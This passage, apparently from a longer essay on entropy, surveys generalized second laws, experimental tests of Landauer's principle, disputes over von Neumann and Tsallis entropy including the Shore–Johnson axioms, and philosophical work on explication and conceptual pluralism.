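For flat distributions, Lieb and Yngvason's recipe gives Shannon entropy. For other distributions it gives two numbers, because the flat entropy used to make a state differs from the entropy of the flat state it can be turned back into. For example, we can turn five equally likely microstates into the bent coin plus a separate set of four equally likely microstates. Making the coin therefore uses ln 5 − ln 4 = 0.223 of flat entropy, which is the coin's min-entropy. In the other direction, mixing can turn the coin into two equally likely microstates, which have an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693. This is the coin's Hartley entropy, which Weilenmann and colleagues call the max-entropy.

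X can become Y if the Hartley entropy of X is below the min-entropy of Y, and it can't if either entropy is lower for Y than for X. In other cases, these two numbers aren't enough to determine whether the change is possible.

This link shows that the axioms behind Clausius's entropy also hold for distributions, which is a much stronger result than a resemblance between two formulas. But it doesn't single out Shannon's formula, because all the Rényi entropies of a flat distribution are equal. For other distributions, the smooth entropies reduce to Shannon entropy only in the limit of many copies.

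### Many second laws for small systems

If a body can also exchange heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature T, the thermal distribution takes over from the flat one. In this setting the recipe gives free energy, again with a lower and an upper version for states out of equilibrium. The lower and upper versions are part of a whole family, which Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues described in *The second laws of quantum thermodynamics* (2015):

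F_α = T × (Rényi divergence of order α from the thermal distribution) − T ln Z.

At order 1, F_α is the ordinary free energy, the average energy minus T times the Shannon entropy. Under the ordinary second law, it never increases when the body exchanges heat but no work with its surroundings. Brandão and colleagues proved that for a small system, every F_α must obey the same rule. For states without quantum superpositions of different energies, these rules are also sufficient, so any change that increases no F_α of non-negative order can be carried out to any desired accuracy, possibly with a catalyst.

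If all the microstates have energy zero, F_α is −T times the Rényi entropy of order α, so the laws require that no Rényi entropy fall. In the majorization example, going from Q = (0.5, 0.5, 0) to P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) raises the Shannon entropy, so the ordinary second law permits the change. But it lowers the min-entropy, so the change is impossible for a single small system.

For many copies of Q, the obstacle disappears if we accept a small error. More generally, when a system has many particles with only short-range forces between them, the free energies of different orders agree closely enough per particle that only the ordinary law constrains the system. Long-range forces can prevent this agreement, so the additional laws may constrain even some large systems.

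The number of second laws that apply also depends on how exactly the catalyst must return to its initial state. If it must return exactly, the whole family applies. If the permitted error is small relative to the catalyst's size, only the ordinary second law applies. If the permitted error is fixed, however small, a sufficiently large catalyst can supply work while staying within it, which Brandão and colleagues call embezzling, and no second law then restricts the system.

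### The heat cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Erasing a memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 leaves it always holding 0, so its Shannon entropy falls by ln 2. For the total entropy not to fall, the surroundings must gain at least that much by absorbing heat.

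Landauer's principle explains why Maxwell's demon can't violate the second law. *Axiomatic information thermodynamics* (Hulse, Schumacher and Westmoreland, 2018) describes a demon that slides a partition into a box containing one gas particle, records which half the particle is in, and uses the record to confine it to a smaller volume. This lowers the entropy of the gas by k ln 2, apparently without raising entropy elsewhere. Every step so far could be reversible, but the demon's memory, which was blank, now holds a bit. The demon must erase that bit before it can repeat the process, and erasing it raises entropy elsewhere by at least k ln 2.

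Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues tested the principle in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012). Their memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser that switched rapidly between two points created two traps, and the bead's position in the left or right trap stood for 0 or 1. To erase the bit, they weakened the laser to lower the barrier between the traps, moved the fluid cell so that the water dragged the bead to one side, and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead and calculated the heat from its movements and the forces on it. Fast erasures released considerably more heat than kT ln 2, but the average fell towards that limit as the team lengthened each cycle.

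Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, in *High-Precision Test of Landauer's Principle in a Feedback Trap* (2014), replaced the laser traps with a computer that repeatedly measured a particle's position and applied the electrical force it would feel in a double trap. For very slow erasure, the work approached 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, and theory predicts kT ln 2, or about 0.693 kT. In a control experiment with similar manipulations that didn't reduce the number of possible states, the work tended to about zero, so the work in the first experiment was due to the erasure and not just to moving a particle around. Single runs sometimes took less work than kT ln 2, which the theory allows because it limits only the average.

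Erasing a full bit can't test Shannon's formula against the Rényi alternatives, because two equally likely outcomes have the same entropy at every Rényi order. Gavrilov, Chétrite and Bechhoefer therefore erased only a fraction of a bit in *Direct measurement of weakly nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs–Shannon form* (2017). If a particle starts in either of two traps with equal probability and ends in a chosen one with probability 0.8, its Shannon entropy falls by 0.193 nats, so the least average work should be 0.193 kT. If order-2 Rényi entropy were the right measure, the least average work would be 0.307 kT. The minimum work in their experiment followed the Shannon curve.

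Later experiments extended the tests to other kinds of memory. In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (2016), Hong, Lambson and colleagues measured the energy lost in resetting tiny magnets and found it consistent with the limit to within two standard deviations. In *Information and Thermodynamics* (2021), Dago, Pereda and colleagues used a vibrating micromechanical lever that loses little energy to friction, and reached the limit, with 1% uncertainty, in as little as a tenth of a second. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2025), Aimet, Tajik and colleagues studied clouds of ultracold atoms instead of single bits. They suddenly changed the conditions in a cloud, reconstructed how its quantum state evolved, and compared the change in one part's entropy with the energy that passed to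 the rest. The results agreed with a general form of the principle.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that removing one natural unit of Shannon entropy at temperature T releases at least kT of heat on average. Other members of the entropy family set the limit if the amount of work must be enough in almost every run, not just on average. Baez remarks that the most convincing uses of Rényi entropy in physics so far involve orders 0 and infinity, partly in studies of this kind of question.

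An exchange rate between heat and information doesn't make them the same concept, though. The philosopher of science John Norton argued in *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005) that before an erasure the bead sits in one trap in every run, and its physical condition is the same whether or not anyone knows which trap. He therefore denies that a memory holding random data has more thermodynamic entropy than one holding known data, and argues that proofs of Landauer's principle go wrong by assuming that it does. Ladyman, Presnell and colleagues replied in *The Connection between Logical and Thermodynamic Irreversibility* (2007) with a proof that considers the device as a whole. If a single device has to reset the memory whatever it contains, and the second law holds on average, then the heat required by Landauer's principle follows. The experiments support that conclusion but can't settle whether the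 uncertainty was a property of the bead, because both sides predict the same readings for this apparatus.

### Disagreement within statistical mechanics

Frigg and Werndl distinguish several statistical entropies in physics, which we have so far treated as one. In Boltzmann's approach, entropy is a property of an individual gas. It measures how many microstates share the gas's large-scale properties, such as pressure. In Gibbs's approach, entropy is a property of a probability distribution over an imaginary collection of gases. Frigg and Werndl show that these entropies approximately agree, up to constants, for large numbers of identical particles that don't interact, but say it is unclear whether they agree when the particles interact.

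They also hold that Gibbs's entropy can only be shown to agree with thermodynamic entropy case by case. This is probably compatible with Jaynes's derivation, even though the derivation works for any set of energy levels. The derivation assumes that the thermal distribution describes the body correctly, and whether it does depends on the particular body.

The dispute over whether Boltzmann's entropy is wrong for interacting particles is largely about which formula should have that name. Jaynes argued in 1965 that it is wrong, by an amount that grows with the size of the system, because it leaves out the potential energy and the effect of the forces on pressure. Frigg and Werndl answer that the formula he used matches Boltzmann's entropy only when there are no such forces, so his result seems useless to them. Jaynes accepted Boltzmann's other formula, k ln W. He showed that whether W is the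 volume of the microstates that together have 99% of the probability or 50%, ln W per particle tends to the Gibbs value in large systems.

A more serious difficulty is that Gibbs's entropy stays constant while a gas approaches equilibrium. The usual remedy is to divide the possible microstates into small cells and average the probabilities within each, since the entropy of the averaged distribution can rise. Jaynes rejected this because the rise depends on how we choose the cells. His own proof of the second law avoids the problem by comparing only the initial and final equilibrium states, but it doesn't describe what happens between them.

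### Is thermodynamic entropy a kind of ignorance?

Chua, in *Degeneration and Entropy*, accepts Jaynes's mathematics but rejects what he concluded from it. Jaynes had warned in 1957 that sharing a formula doesn't by itself connect two fields, and he offered his new interpretation as the connection. Chua argues that the interpretation adds nothing. Shannon entropy measures how flat a distribution is, whether its probabilities are beliefs or frequencies, so we can maximise it without mentioning ignorance. Jaynes also left the microscopic causes of a system's behaviour to a separate "objective statistical mechanics", which his paper doesn't provide.

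Chua adds that Jaynes's rule made no new predictions and sidesteps an old question. Many textbooks justify the usual distributions by assuming that a system eventually passes through all the microstates open to it. Jaynes says his rule gives the same predictions whether or not real systems do this, but Chua thinks a physical theory ought to tell us whether they do. He quotes the philosopher David Albert, who asked whether anyone can seriously think that our ignorance helps to make milk dissolve in coffee.

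Jaynes partly answers this in his 1965 paper, where he says that W measures our ignorance of the microstate but also, "on the 'objective' side", how little control an experimenter has over it when only quantities like volume and temperature are adjustable. Someone who repeats the experiment will start from a different microstate each time, whatever anyone knows or believes. Weilenmann and colleagues are closer to Jaynes's 1957 view, and conclude that entropy depends on the observer and is therefore subjective. The derivation of dH = dQ/T doesn't depend on who is right, because none of its steps uses the meaning of the probabilities. Chua's objection therefore counts against saying that thermodynamic entropy *is* ignorance, but not against the theorem that links it to Shannon's formula.

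### The dispute over von Neumann entropy

In 1932, long before Jaynes, von Neumann tried to show using heat alone that the von Neumann entropy of a quantum state is its thermodynamic entropy. The von Neumann entropy is the Shannon entropy of the state's probabilities when we describe it as a mixture of perfectly distinguishable states.

A box of volume V holds N particles, 80% in one state and 20% in another that is perfectly distinguishable from it. Membranes that let through only one kind can separate them into two boxes, each of volume V, without work or heat. Compressing the first kind to 0.8V and the second to 0.2V at constant temperature releases NkT × (−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2) of heat, or 0.500 kT per particle. A reversible quantum process can then convert all the particles to the same state without exchanging heat. Joining the boxes gives N particles in a volume V again, now all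 in the same state. By Clausius's definition, the original mixture must have had 0.500 k more entropy per particle than this final gas, which equals the mixture's von Neumann entropy.

Hemmo and Shenker objected in *Von Neumann's Entropy Does Not Correspond to Thermodynamic Entropy* (2006) that von Neumann's argument fails for a single particle. After the separation, the particle is in one of the two boxes. Once we look to see which, we can push in the wall of the empty box without doing work, so no heat flows and the thermodynamic entropy stays the same, even though the von Neumann entropy has changed. In their view, the two quantities agree at most in the limit of infinitely many particles.

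Prunkl replies in *On the Equivalence of von Neumann and Thermodynamic Entropy* (2020) that this reasoning would permit a violation of the second law and also miscalculates the von Neumann entropy. Chua also defends the correspondence in *Does Von Neumann Entropy Correspond to Thermodynamic Entropy?* (2021), arguing that Hemmo and Shenker apply thermodynamics where it was never meant to hold and misunderstand the role of approximation in physics. The answer depends largely on whether we count the record of which box held the particle. The record's Shannon entropy is 0.500, so by Landauer's principle, erasing it releases at least 0.500 kT of heat, the amount missing from the single-particle case.

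## Fits to data and the dispute over Tsallis entropy

Jaynes's rule of maximising entropy can use formulas other than Shannon's. Tsallis proposed his entropy for this purpose, and its supporters say that the resulting distributions match data that the usual ones do not. Critics reply that the entropy is inconsistent with thermodynamics, or that it adds information the data do not contain.

### From an entropy to a power law

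Suppose again that we know only the average energy of a body. At the maximum, shifting a little probability between microstates cannot raise the entropy unless it changes the average energy or the total probability. For this to hold, the derivative of the entropy with respect to each p must be a linear function of the energy E. For Shannon entropy the derivative is −ln p − 1, so ln p is linear in E and p falls exponentially. For Tsallis entropy the derivative is proportional to p^(α − 1), so for orders between 0 and 1

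p ∝ (1 + cE)^(−1/(1 − α)),

where c is a positive constant. At high energies this is a power law. At order ½, for example, doubling a high energy divides the probability by about four. For orders above 1, the probability instead reaches zero at a finite energy.

Most physicists who use Tsallis entropy replace the ordinary average energy with an "escort" average, which weights each microstate by p^α instead of p. The result is then

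p ∝ (1 + (q − 1)x)^(−1/(q − 1)),

where q is the order and x is the energy in suitable units. This curve, the q-exponential, has a power-law tail when q is above 1 and becomes e^(−x) as q approaches 1. Ordinary averages give the same curve at order 2 − q, so a curve with q = 1.1 could come from Tsallis entropy of order 1.1 or 0.9.

At low energies the q-exponential is hard to tell from an ordinary exponential. With q = 1.1, it is 5% higher at x = 1, 21 times as high at x = 10, and about ten million times as high at x = 30. The evidence therefore comes mostly from rare events.

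### Cold atoms and colliding protons

The best case for a predicted order comes from cold atoms in an optical lattice, a regular pattern of hills and valleys that crossed laser beams create. The same light slows the atoms, but it acts only weakly on the fastest ones, so more atoms keep a high speed than in an ordinary gas. Tsallis (2015), in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms for Wide Classes*, gives the formula for their velocities, which follow a q-exponential in the square of the velocity with

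q = 1 + 44 E_R/U₀.

Here U₀ is the depth of the valleys and E_R is the recoil energy, the energy a resting atom gains from absorbing or emitting one photon. A depth of 440 recoil energies gives q = 1.1, and a depth of 100 gives 1.44. Below 66 recoil energies, q exceeds 5/3 and the formula implies an infinite average kinetic energy, so in practice the tail must end somewhere.

Eric Lutz derived this formula in 2003 by solving an equation for how the light changes the atoms' momenta, without needing to maximise any entropy. Three years later, Douglas, Bergamini and Renzoni measured the momenta and found a nearly Gaussian distribution in deep lattices and power-law tails in shallow ones, as he had predicted. Their experiment is therefore good evidence for the distribution but much weaker evidence for the principle that Tsallis derives it from.

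At colliders, physicists have fitted the order afterwards. When protons collide at high energy they produce many hadrons, which are particles made of quarks, and detectors record each one's momentum at right angles to the beam. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, report that the best fits to data from the RHIC and LHC colliders have q between 1.05 and 1.10, depending on the type of collision. (With the ordinary averages that they assume elsewhere in the paper, the order would be 0.90 to 0.95.)

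They also describe the usual explanation, which is that the temperature varies from collision to collision and the data pool all the collisions. In any one collision, the other particles act as a heat bath for the measured hadron, so its momentum follows an ordinary Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution. If the inverse temperature follows a gamma distribution, the average of these exponentials is exactly a q-exponential, so the pooled data can follow Tsallis's formula even though each collision follows Boltzmann–Gibbs statistics. In that case, q − 1 is the variance of the inverse temperature divided by the square of its mean, and a q of 1.1 means that the inverse temperature typically varies by about 32%.

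Other values of q come from theory alone:

| System | q | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic map (a simple equation for population growth) at the onset of chaos | 0.2445 | Derived from how fast nearby starting points separate |
| Chain of quantum magnets at its critical point | 0.083 | Calculated so that the entropy of a block grows with its length |
| Random process that depends on its own history | 1.25 | Set by the rules of the process |

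The last row comes from *How multiplicity determines entropy* (Hanel, Thurner and Gell-Mann, 2014). For a process they constructed, they count the histories that lead to given frequencies. This method gives Shannon entropy when draws are independent, but here it gives Tsallis entropy. They checked the result by simulating a process with 50 states. This is a real derivation, with the order of the entropy fixed in advance, but the process is not one found in nature.

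### What a good fit proves

A q-exponential can fit the data well even if the system does not maximise Tsallis entropy, because other assumptions lead to the same curve. Maximising Rényi entropy of the same order gives the same distribution. Maximising Shannon entropy does too, if we fix the average of ln(1 + cE) instead of the average energy. Korbel adds derivations from ordinary statistical mechanics, including one for a body whose heat bath is so small that the bath's heat capacity determines q.

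Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, question why anyone would need a maximum-entropy principle if they already have the full distribution and can fit q to it. The principle is meant for cases where we know only an average or two. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) makes the related objection that fitting q uses the same data twice, once to choose the prior assumptions and once to test them.

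Tsallis replies that calculating q requires exact knowledge of the microscopic dynamics, which we rarely have. He compares fitting q to working out the orbits of the planets. Newton's theory implies that the orbits are roughly ellipses, but astronomers get the details from observation. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a fitted orbit also predicts where the planet will be next year. A fitted q would deserve similar trust if it also predicted a different measurement on the same system.

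### Nauenberg's objection about temperature

In 2003 the physicist Michael Nauenberg, in *A critique of q-entropy for thermal statistics*, argued that Tsallis entropy cannot be thermodynamic entropy. When two bodies in contact reach equilibrium, a small transfer of energy between them leaves their total entropy unchanged. If entropy is additive, one body gains as much as the other loses. Temperature is the ratio of the change in energy to the change in entropy, so the two temperatures are equal. The extra term in Tsallis's rule for independent systems changes this condition to

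[1 + (1 − α) S(A)] T(A) = [1 + (1 − α) S(B)] T(B),

with k set to 1. At order 2, if S(A) is 0.2 and S(B) is 0.5, then B must be 1.6 times as hot as A although no heat flows between them.

Supporters of Tsallis entropy had proposed defining temperature as the whole expression on each side, which amounts to replacing Tsallis entropy with Rényi entropy. Nauenberg answers that this works only if both bodies have the same q. If each kind of body has its own q, as the fits suggest, there is no rule for their joint entropy, and an ordinary thermometer could not measure the temperature of a body with q different from 1.

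He also objects that maximising Tsallis entropy makes bodies correlated even if they do not interact. In an ideal gas, the energies of any two particles would be correlated and the total energy would not be proportional to the number of particles. For radiation in a cavity, the energy per unit volume would depend on the size of the cavity. Some researchers had fitted q to the cosmic background radiation using an expansion that requires the volume to be small compared with the cube of a wavelength of about a millimetre, although the volume in this case is that of the universe.

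In *Comment on "Critique of q-entropy for thermal statistics" by M. Nauenberg*, Tsallis answers that Nauenberg's argument assumes weak coupling, which long-range forces rule out. If every particle attracts every other, the energy per particle grows without limit as the system gets larger, however weak each attraction is. He also describes a simulation of rotating magnets that all act on one another. They stay in a state that is not ordinary equilibrium for a long time, and a "thermometer" made of magnets with only short-range forces still settles at their temperature.

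The simulation shows that such a thermometer can work. But it defines temperature by the average kinetic energy, without using Tsallis entropy, and Tsallis says only that his statistics might well describe the state. Nauenberg adds in *Reply to C. Tsallis's "Comments on Critique of q-entropy for thermal statistics"* that his critique concerned only thermal equilibrium, so examples such as the logistic map are not relevant to it. His objection therefore looks sound for bodies in equilibrium with short-range forces, where there is little need for Tsallis entropy, but it leaves open whether the entropy is useful elsewhere.

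### The Shore–Johnson axioms

Pressé and colleagues moved the argument from heat to inference. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson had asked what a good method of inferring a distribution should be like, rather than what a good measure of uncertainty should be like. The method is to choose, among all distributions that agree with the data, the one that maximises some function H. Jizba and Korbel list five requirements:

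1. Uniqueness: the method gives one answer.
2. Relabelling: the names of the outcomes make no difference.
3. Subset independence: data about one group of outcomes do not affect the relative probabilities within another group.
4. System independence: if we have separate data about two independent systems, it makes no difference whether we treat them separately or together.
5. Maximality: without any data, all outcomes are equally likely.

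The first three requirements imply that H is a sum of some function f(p) over the outcomes, or an increasing function of such a sum. The dispute is about the fourth. Suppose we know one average for system A and another for system B. Maximising H for the pair makes the derivative f′(p) the sum of a term that depends only on A's outcome and one that depends only on B's. Shore and Johnson took the fourth requirement to mean that the joint probability must be a product, p = uv, where u and v are the probabilities of the two separate outcomes. f′ must therefore turn products into sums, so it is a logarithm and H is Shannon entropy.

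Two bent coins show what happens otherwise. Suppose we know only that each lands heads 80% of the time:

| Entropy maximised | Two heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Tsallis, order 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Maximizing Shannon entropy gives a distribution in which the coins are independent. Maximizing order-2 Tsallis entropy instead gives one in which they never both land tails, although we have no data about how they behave together. Pressé and colleagues call such a correlation a bias that the data do not warrant.

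Despite the title of their paper, the problem is not specific to non-additive entropies. They point out that Burg entropy, the sum of ln p, is additive and fails in the same way. So does Rényi entropy of every order except 1, because it is maximized by the same distribution as Tsallis entropy. Their argument is a reason to avoid both Rényi and Tsallis entropy in this kind of inference, but it cannot justify keeping Rényi entropy in the family while excluding Tsallis entropy.

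*Overcoming the Artificial Biases for the Nonadditive q-Entropy* (2018) accepts the objection and says it casts doubt on everything the field has found by fitting data, but the paper aims to remove the bias rather than abandon the entropy.

### Tsallis's reply

Tsallis argues that the axioms suit only systems whose parts can be described separately. *Generalized molecular chaos hypothesis and H-theorem* (2009) had already argued that strongly correlated systems fall outside Shore and Johnson's theorem. Their number of possible states, W, may grow much more slowly than exponentially with the number of parts, N. If W = N², for example, doubling N from 100 to 200 raises Shannon entropy only from 9.2 to 10.6. Tsallis entropy of order ½ rises from 198 to 398, so it is nearly proportional to N, as thermodynamic entropy should be. In general, if W = N^ρ, Tsallis entropy has this property at order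 1 − 1/ρ. Other kinds of growth need other entropies, so Tsallis does not claim that his formula covers every correlated system.

In *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment on our "Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions"*, Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2015) answer that Shannon entropy handles correlations of any strength, provided that the correlations come from the data or the prior distribution. In the Ising model of magnetism, for example, maximising Shannon entropy gives correlated atoms if the data include how often neighbouring atoms point the same way, and independent atoms otherwise. Whether entropy grows in proportion to the system's size should then be calculated from the inferred distribution, not used to choose which function to maximise.

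They are right that strong correlations alone do not require a new entropy. But this does not refute Tsallis's calculation, which is about how entropy grows with the size of a system, not how to infer a distribution.

Pressé and colleagues also disagree with Tsallis about where power laws should come from. They would keep Shannon entropy and fix the average of a logarithm. *A maximum entropy framework for non-exponential distributions* (2015) similarly puts the unusual behaviour into an energy-like term. Tsallis objects that freely chosen constraints can produce any distribution from any entropy. This is a fair warning, but choosing the entropy's order freely raises a similar worry, so either choice needs a reason independent of the fit.

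### How much the axioms allow

The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink had argued in 1995 that Shore and Johnson's axioms do not single out Shannon entropy. On his reading they allow any increasing function of

(Σ p^α)^(1/(1 − α)), for any positive order α.

This is the ecologists' Hill number, so Rényi and Tsallis entropy of every positive order qualify. Jizba and Korbel defend this result and say the disagreement is about the step to p = uv. They argue that having no data about an interaction is different from knowing that there is none, so treating the systems as independent requires a further axiom, which they call strong system independence.

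On this view, the fourth axiom only requires that we infer the same distribution for each system whether we treat it alone or as part of the pair. The coins meet this requirement, since each still lands heads 80% of the time, but some other cases do not. For example, suppose one system has energies 0, 1 and 2 with an average of 0.397, and a second has two energies, the higher of which has probability 0.237. At order ½ with ordinary averages, the middle state of the first system gets a probability of 0.205 if we treat it alone and 0.202 if we treat the pair. The difference is small, but it means that even this weaker requirement rules out some orders.

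Uffink's class is easier to defend if we know that the systems are independent and compare only product distributions. Σ p^α for the pair is then the product of the two separate sums, so treating the systems together or separately gives the same answer for every α. Shannon entropy differs from the rest of the class because maximizing it yields independence even when we don't assume it.

Jizba and Korbel also give a case where this default goes wrong. Two quantum particles are entangled if their joint state is not a mixture of states in which each particle has its own state. If we know only the average b of a particular joint measurement, and b is between 0.414 and 0.5, maximising Shannon entropy gives an entangled state, although some unentangled states fit the data equally well. With b = 0.45, the largest probability in the inferred state is 0.526, and a value above 0.5 means the state is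 entangled. Maximising order-2 Tsallis entropy gives 0.475. So maximising Shannon entropy can also lead us to infer structure that isn't needed to fit the data, at least when the measurement involves both particles at once.

*When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (Jizba and Korbel, 2019) derives Uffink's class another way, by loosening the grouping condition in Khinchin's axioms. If the entropy must also be a plain sum over outcomes, only the Tsallis entropies remain, as in Enciso and Tempesta's theorem.

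*Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) narrows the class again with a new requirement. Its example is inferring how many people are in each room of a building. If one report gives only the number of people on a floor and another gives only how they divide among its rooms, changing the first should not change the inferred division. Rényi and Tsallis entropies can meet this requirement. But if the same must hold for other totals, such as the floor's rent when rooms charge different amounts per person, only Shannon entropy is left. The result shows precisely what separates Shannon entropy from the others, but none of Shore and Johnson's axioms covers totals weighted in this way, so supporters of the wider class can reject the new requirement.

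### Where the dispute stands

Korbel, reviewing the debate in June 2026, sides with the wider class. He holds that we should require p = uv only when we know that the systems are independent, and that a fitted distribution has to be interpreted together with its constraints and physical setting. The disagreement remains because the parties apply different tests:

| Test | Shannon | Rényi, other orders | Tsallis, other orders |
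|---|---|---|---|
| Entropies of independent systems add up (Gour and Tomamichel) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bodies in equilibrium share a temperature and stay uncorrelated if they do not interact (Nauenberg) | Yes | No | No |
| Separate data lead to independent systems (Pressé and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Entropy is proportional to N when there are N^ρ equally likely states (Tsallis) | No | No | At order 1 − 1/ρ |
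| A sum over outcomes whose value for a pair follows from the parts (Enciso and Tempesta) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Belongs to Uffink's class (Jizba and Korbel) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for positive orders |

No column passes every test, but the failures matter only for particular uses. Someone who wants to infer a distribution from separate data without adding correlations should not maximise Tsallis entropy, even if its curves fit well. The failures do not affect the formula that converts Tsallis entropy into Rényi entropy, which holds whether or not any physical system maximises either.

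## Conceptual analysis of when several definitions of one term are legitimate

Part of the dispute over Tsallis entropy is about whether to call it an entropy. Gour and Tomamichel reserve the word for additive measures, Tsallis's supporters don't, and calculation can't settle which usage is correct. Philosophers have studied the same problem with words such as "confirmation", "species" and "hardness". Their arguments suggest a way to distinguish a useful set of definitions from a confused one.

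### Replacing a vague term with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the name explication to the procedure of defining a vague term for use in science. De Benedetto (2023) quotes his description from 1950, the transformation of "an inexact, prescientific concept" into a new exact one. We first use examples to make clear which use of the old term we care about, and then propose a replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, gives his four criteria for a good replacement:

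- Similarity: it can do the work for which we wanted the old term.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are clear, if possible in a precise language such as mathematics.
- Fruitfulness: it helps us to state laws, or connects to theories that already work well.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

All four criteria are matters of degree, and greater fruitfulness can justify less similarity. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists found it more useful to classify them separately. An explication can therefore contradict a clear case of ordinary usage without being a mistake.

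Carnap also allowed several replacements for one term. When scientists say that evidence confirms a theory, they may mean that the theory is probable given the evidence, or that the evidence has made it more probable. If a positive test raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 15%, it confirms the disease in the second sense but not the first.

Mixing the two senses leads to absurd results. Here are two principles that both sound right: evidence confirms any hypothesis that implies it, and evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever follows from that hypothesis. Now take the claim "it rained today and the moon is made of cheese". It implies that it rained today, so by the first principle the rain confirms it. It also implies that the moon is made of cheese, so by the second principle the rain confirms that too. By the same argument, any fact would confirm any claim.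 Carl Hempel had published a paradox of this kind in 1945. Carnap's distinction resolves it, because the first principle is true only of raising a probability and the second only of making it high. (He admitted that he had mixed up the two senses himself in parts of the first edition of his book.)

On Carnap's view, no replacement for a concept is the correct one, and we can only ask which is better for a given purpose. Brun (2016) similarly describes explication as re-engineering a concept for theoretical purposes. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and disappear once we state them precisely. This reply works well for Hempel's paradox, but less well for someone who wanted to understand the original concept.

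Strawson's objection has little force against the entropies. Clausius coined the word for an exact quantity, so there was no everyday concept of entropy to lose. Shannon and Rényi made the vague idea of uncertainty exact, and the bent coin's five values come from five explications of that idea. But Carnap's criteria apply to one replacement at a time, and don't determine whether several good ones should keep sharing a name.

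### Whether to keep the shared word

Taylor and Vickers (2016), in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, say that a term has fragmented if people used to think it had one meaning but it turns out to have several, which serve different theoretical uses and none of which is privileged. They mention entropy as a possible case. On their account, researchers introduce a term when they know only a few of the relevant phenomena, and later stretch it to cover new ones that are similar but not quite the same. Every proposed definition runs into counterexamples, as the Pope may be a counterexample to defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man". People then start to judge definitions by how useful they are, and usually find that more than one is useful.

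The argument for abandoning a fragmented term is that such terms cause disputes about words that look like disputes about facts. In 2005 the philosopher Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics is inconsistent, and Gordon Belot and others denied it. According to Taylor and Vickers, Frisch and Belot agreed about almost all of the theory's content but differed slightly over what counts as "classical electrodynamics", which made the theory inconsistent for Frisch and consistent for Belot. Frisch had explained what he meant by "theory", but other philosophers still misread him. Taylor and Vickers conclude that careful definitions are not enough to prevent such misreadings, and that dropping the term would prevent them.

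Taylor and Vickers use the example of hardness to show why people keep such terms anyway. In materials science, "hard" can mean difficult to scratch, to dent or to break, among other things. Glass scratches copper, but a hammer blow that only dents copper will shatter glass, so it makes little sense to ask which is harder. In 1942 S. R. Williams considered whether his field should drop the word and decided it shouldn't. Taylor and Vickers accept that people who work with materials will always use it, but they would name the specific property instead where the differences matter. They call this policy selective eliminativism. The case for dropping a term is stronger the more theoretical roles it has, and the more an argument depends on exactly what it means.

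Entropy researchers already name the specific measure, such as "min-entropy" or "Rényi entropy of order 2", when the difference matters. In the dispute over Tsallis entropy, asking whether the measure is additive is more productive than asking whether it is really an entropy.

Taylor and Vickers think we lose very little by dropping a term. This seems less true when general results hold for everything the term covers. The theorem that every additive entropy is an average of Rényi entropies applies even to measures nobody has proposed yet, so we can't state it by naming each measure separately. If we gave up "entropy", we would soon need another word for the same purpose.

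### What species concepts have and lack

Biologists have more than twenty definitions of "species". Magnus (2012), in *What species can teach us about theory*, considers three main types:

| Type | What puts two organisms in one species | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Character-based | Shared observable or chemical features | Ignores ancestry, and no threshold says how much difference is enough |
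| Biological | Belonging to a group that interbreeds | Asexual organisms, and populations separated by place or time |
| Phylogenetic | Common descent, in the smallest groups that can evolve | Ancestry is often unknown, and bacteria exchange genes across lineages |

Magnus argues that all three are legitimate because each is more useful than the others for some organisms and purposes, and none could replace all the rest. An individual biologist may still need only one. For instance, someone who studies mammals can usually rely on the interbreeding definition, but someone who studies bacteria can't.

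He also denies that this kind of pluralism lets anything count as a species. Broccoli and Brussels sprouts both belong to *Brassica oleracea*, and cooks have a good reason to separate them, but not a biological one. A creationist's definition fails because it does worse than the three types in the table at describing and explaining organisms.

Having several definitions also causes practical problems, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) reports worries that disorder in the classification of species makes it harder to protect biodiversity. Part of the difficulty is that the definitions have no exact relation to one another. The number of phylogenetic species in a forest can't be calculated from the number of interbreeding groups, so a conservationist who changes definitions has to classify the organisms again. An ecologist who changes the order of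 a Rényi entropy, by contrast, only has to redo a calculation from the same species abundances.

### Local rules and the inferences they allow

Some philosophers describe terms like "hardness" as patchworks. Each patch is a use of the term with its own measuring techniques, scale, and rules about what we may infer. A scratch test shows which of two materials will mark the other, but not which will survive a fall. Mark Wilson developed the patchwork idea in 2006. Burnston and Haueis, in *Evolving Concepts of “Hierarchy” in Systems Neuroscience*, contrast his view that patchworks are inevitable with Philipp Haueis's view that they can help science progress.

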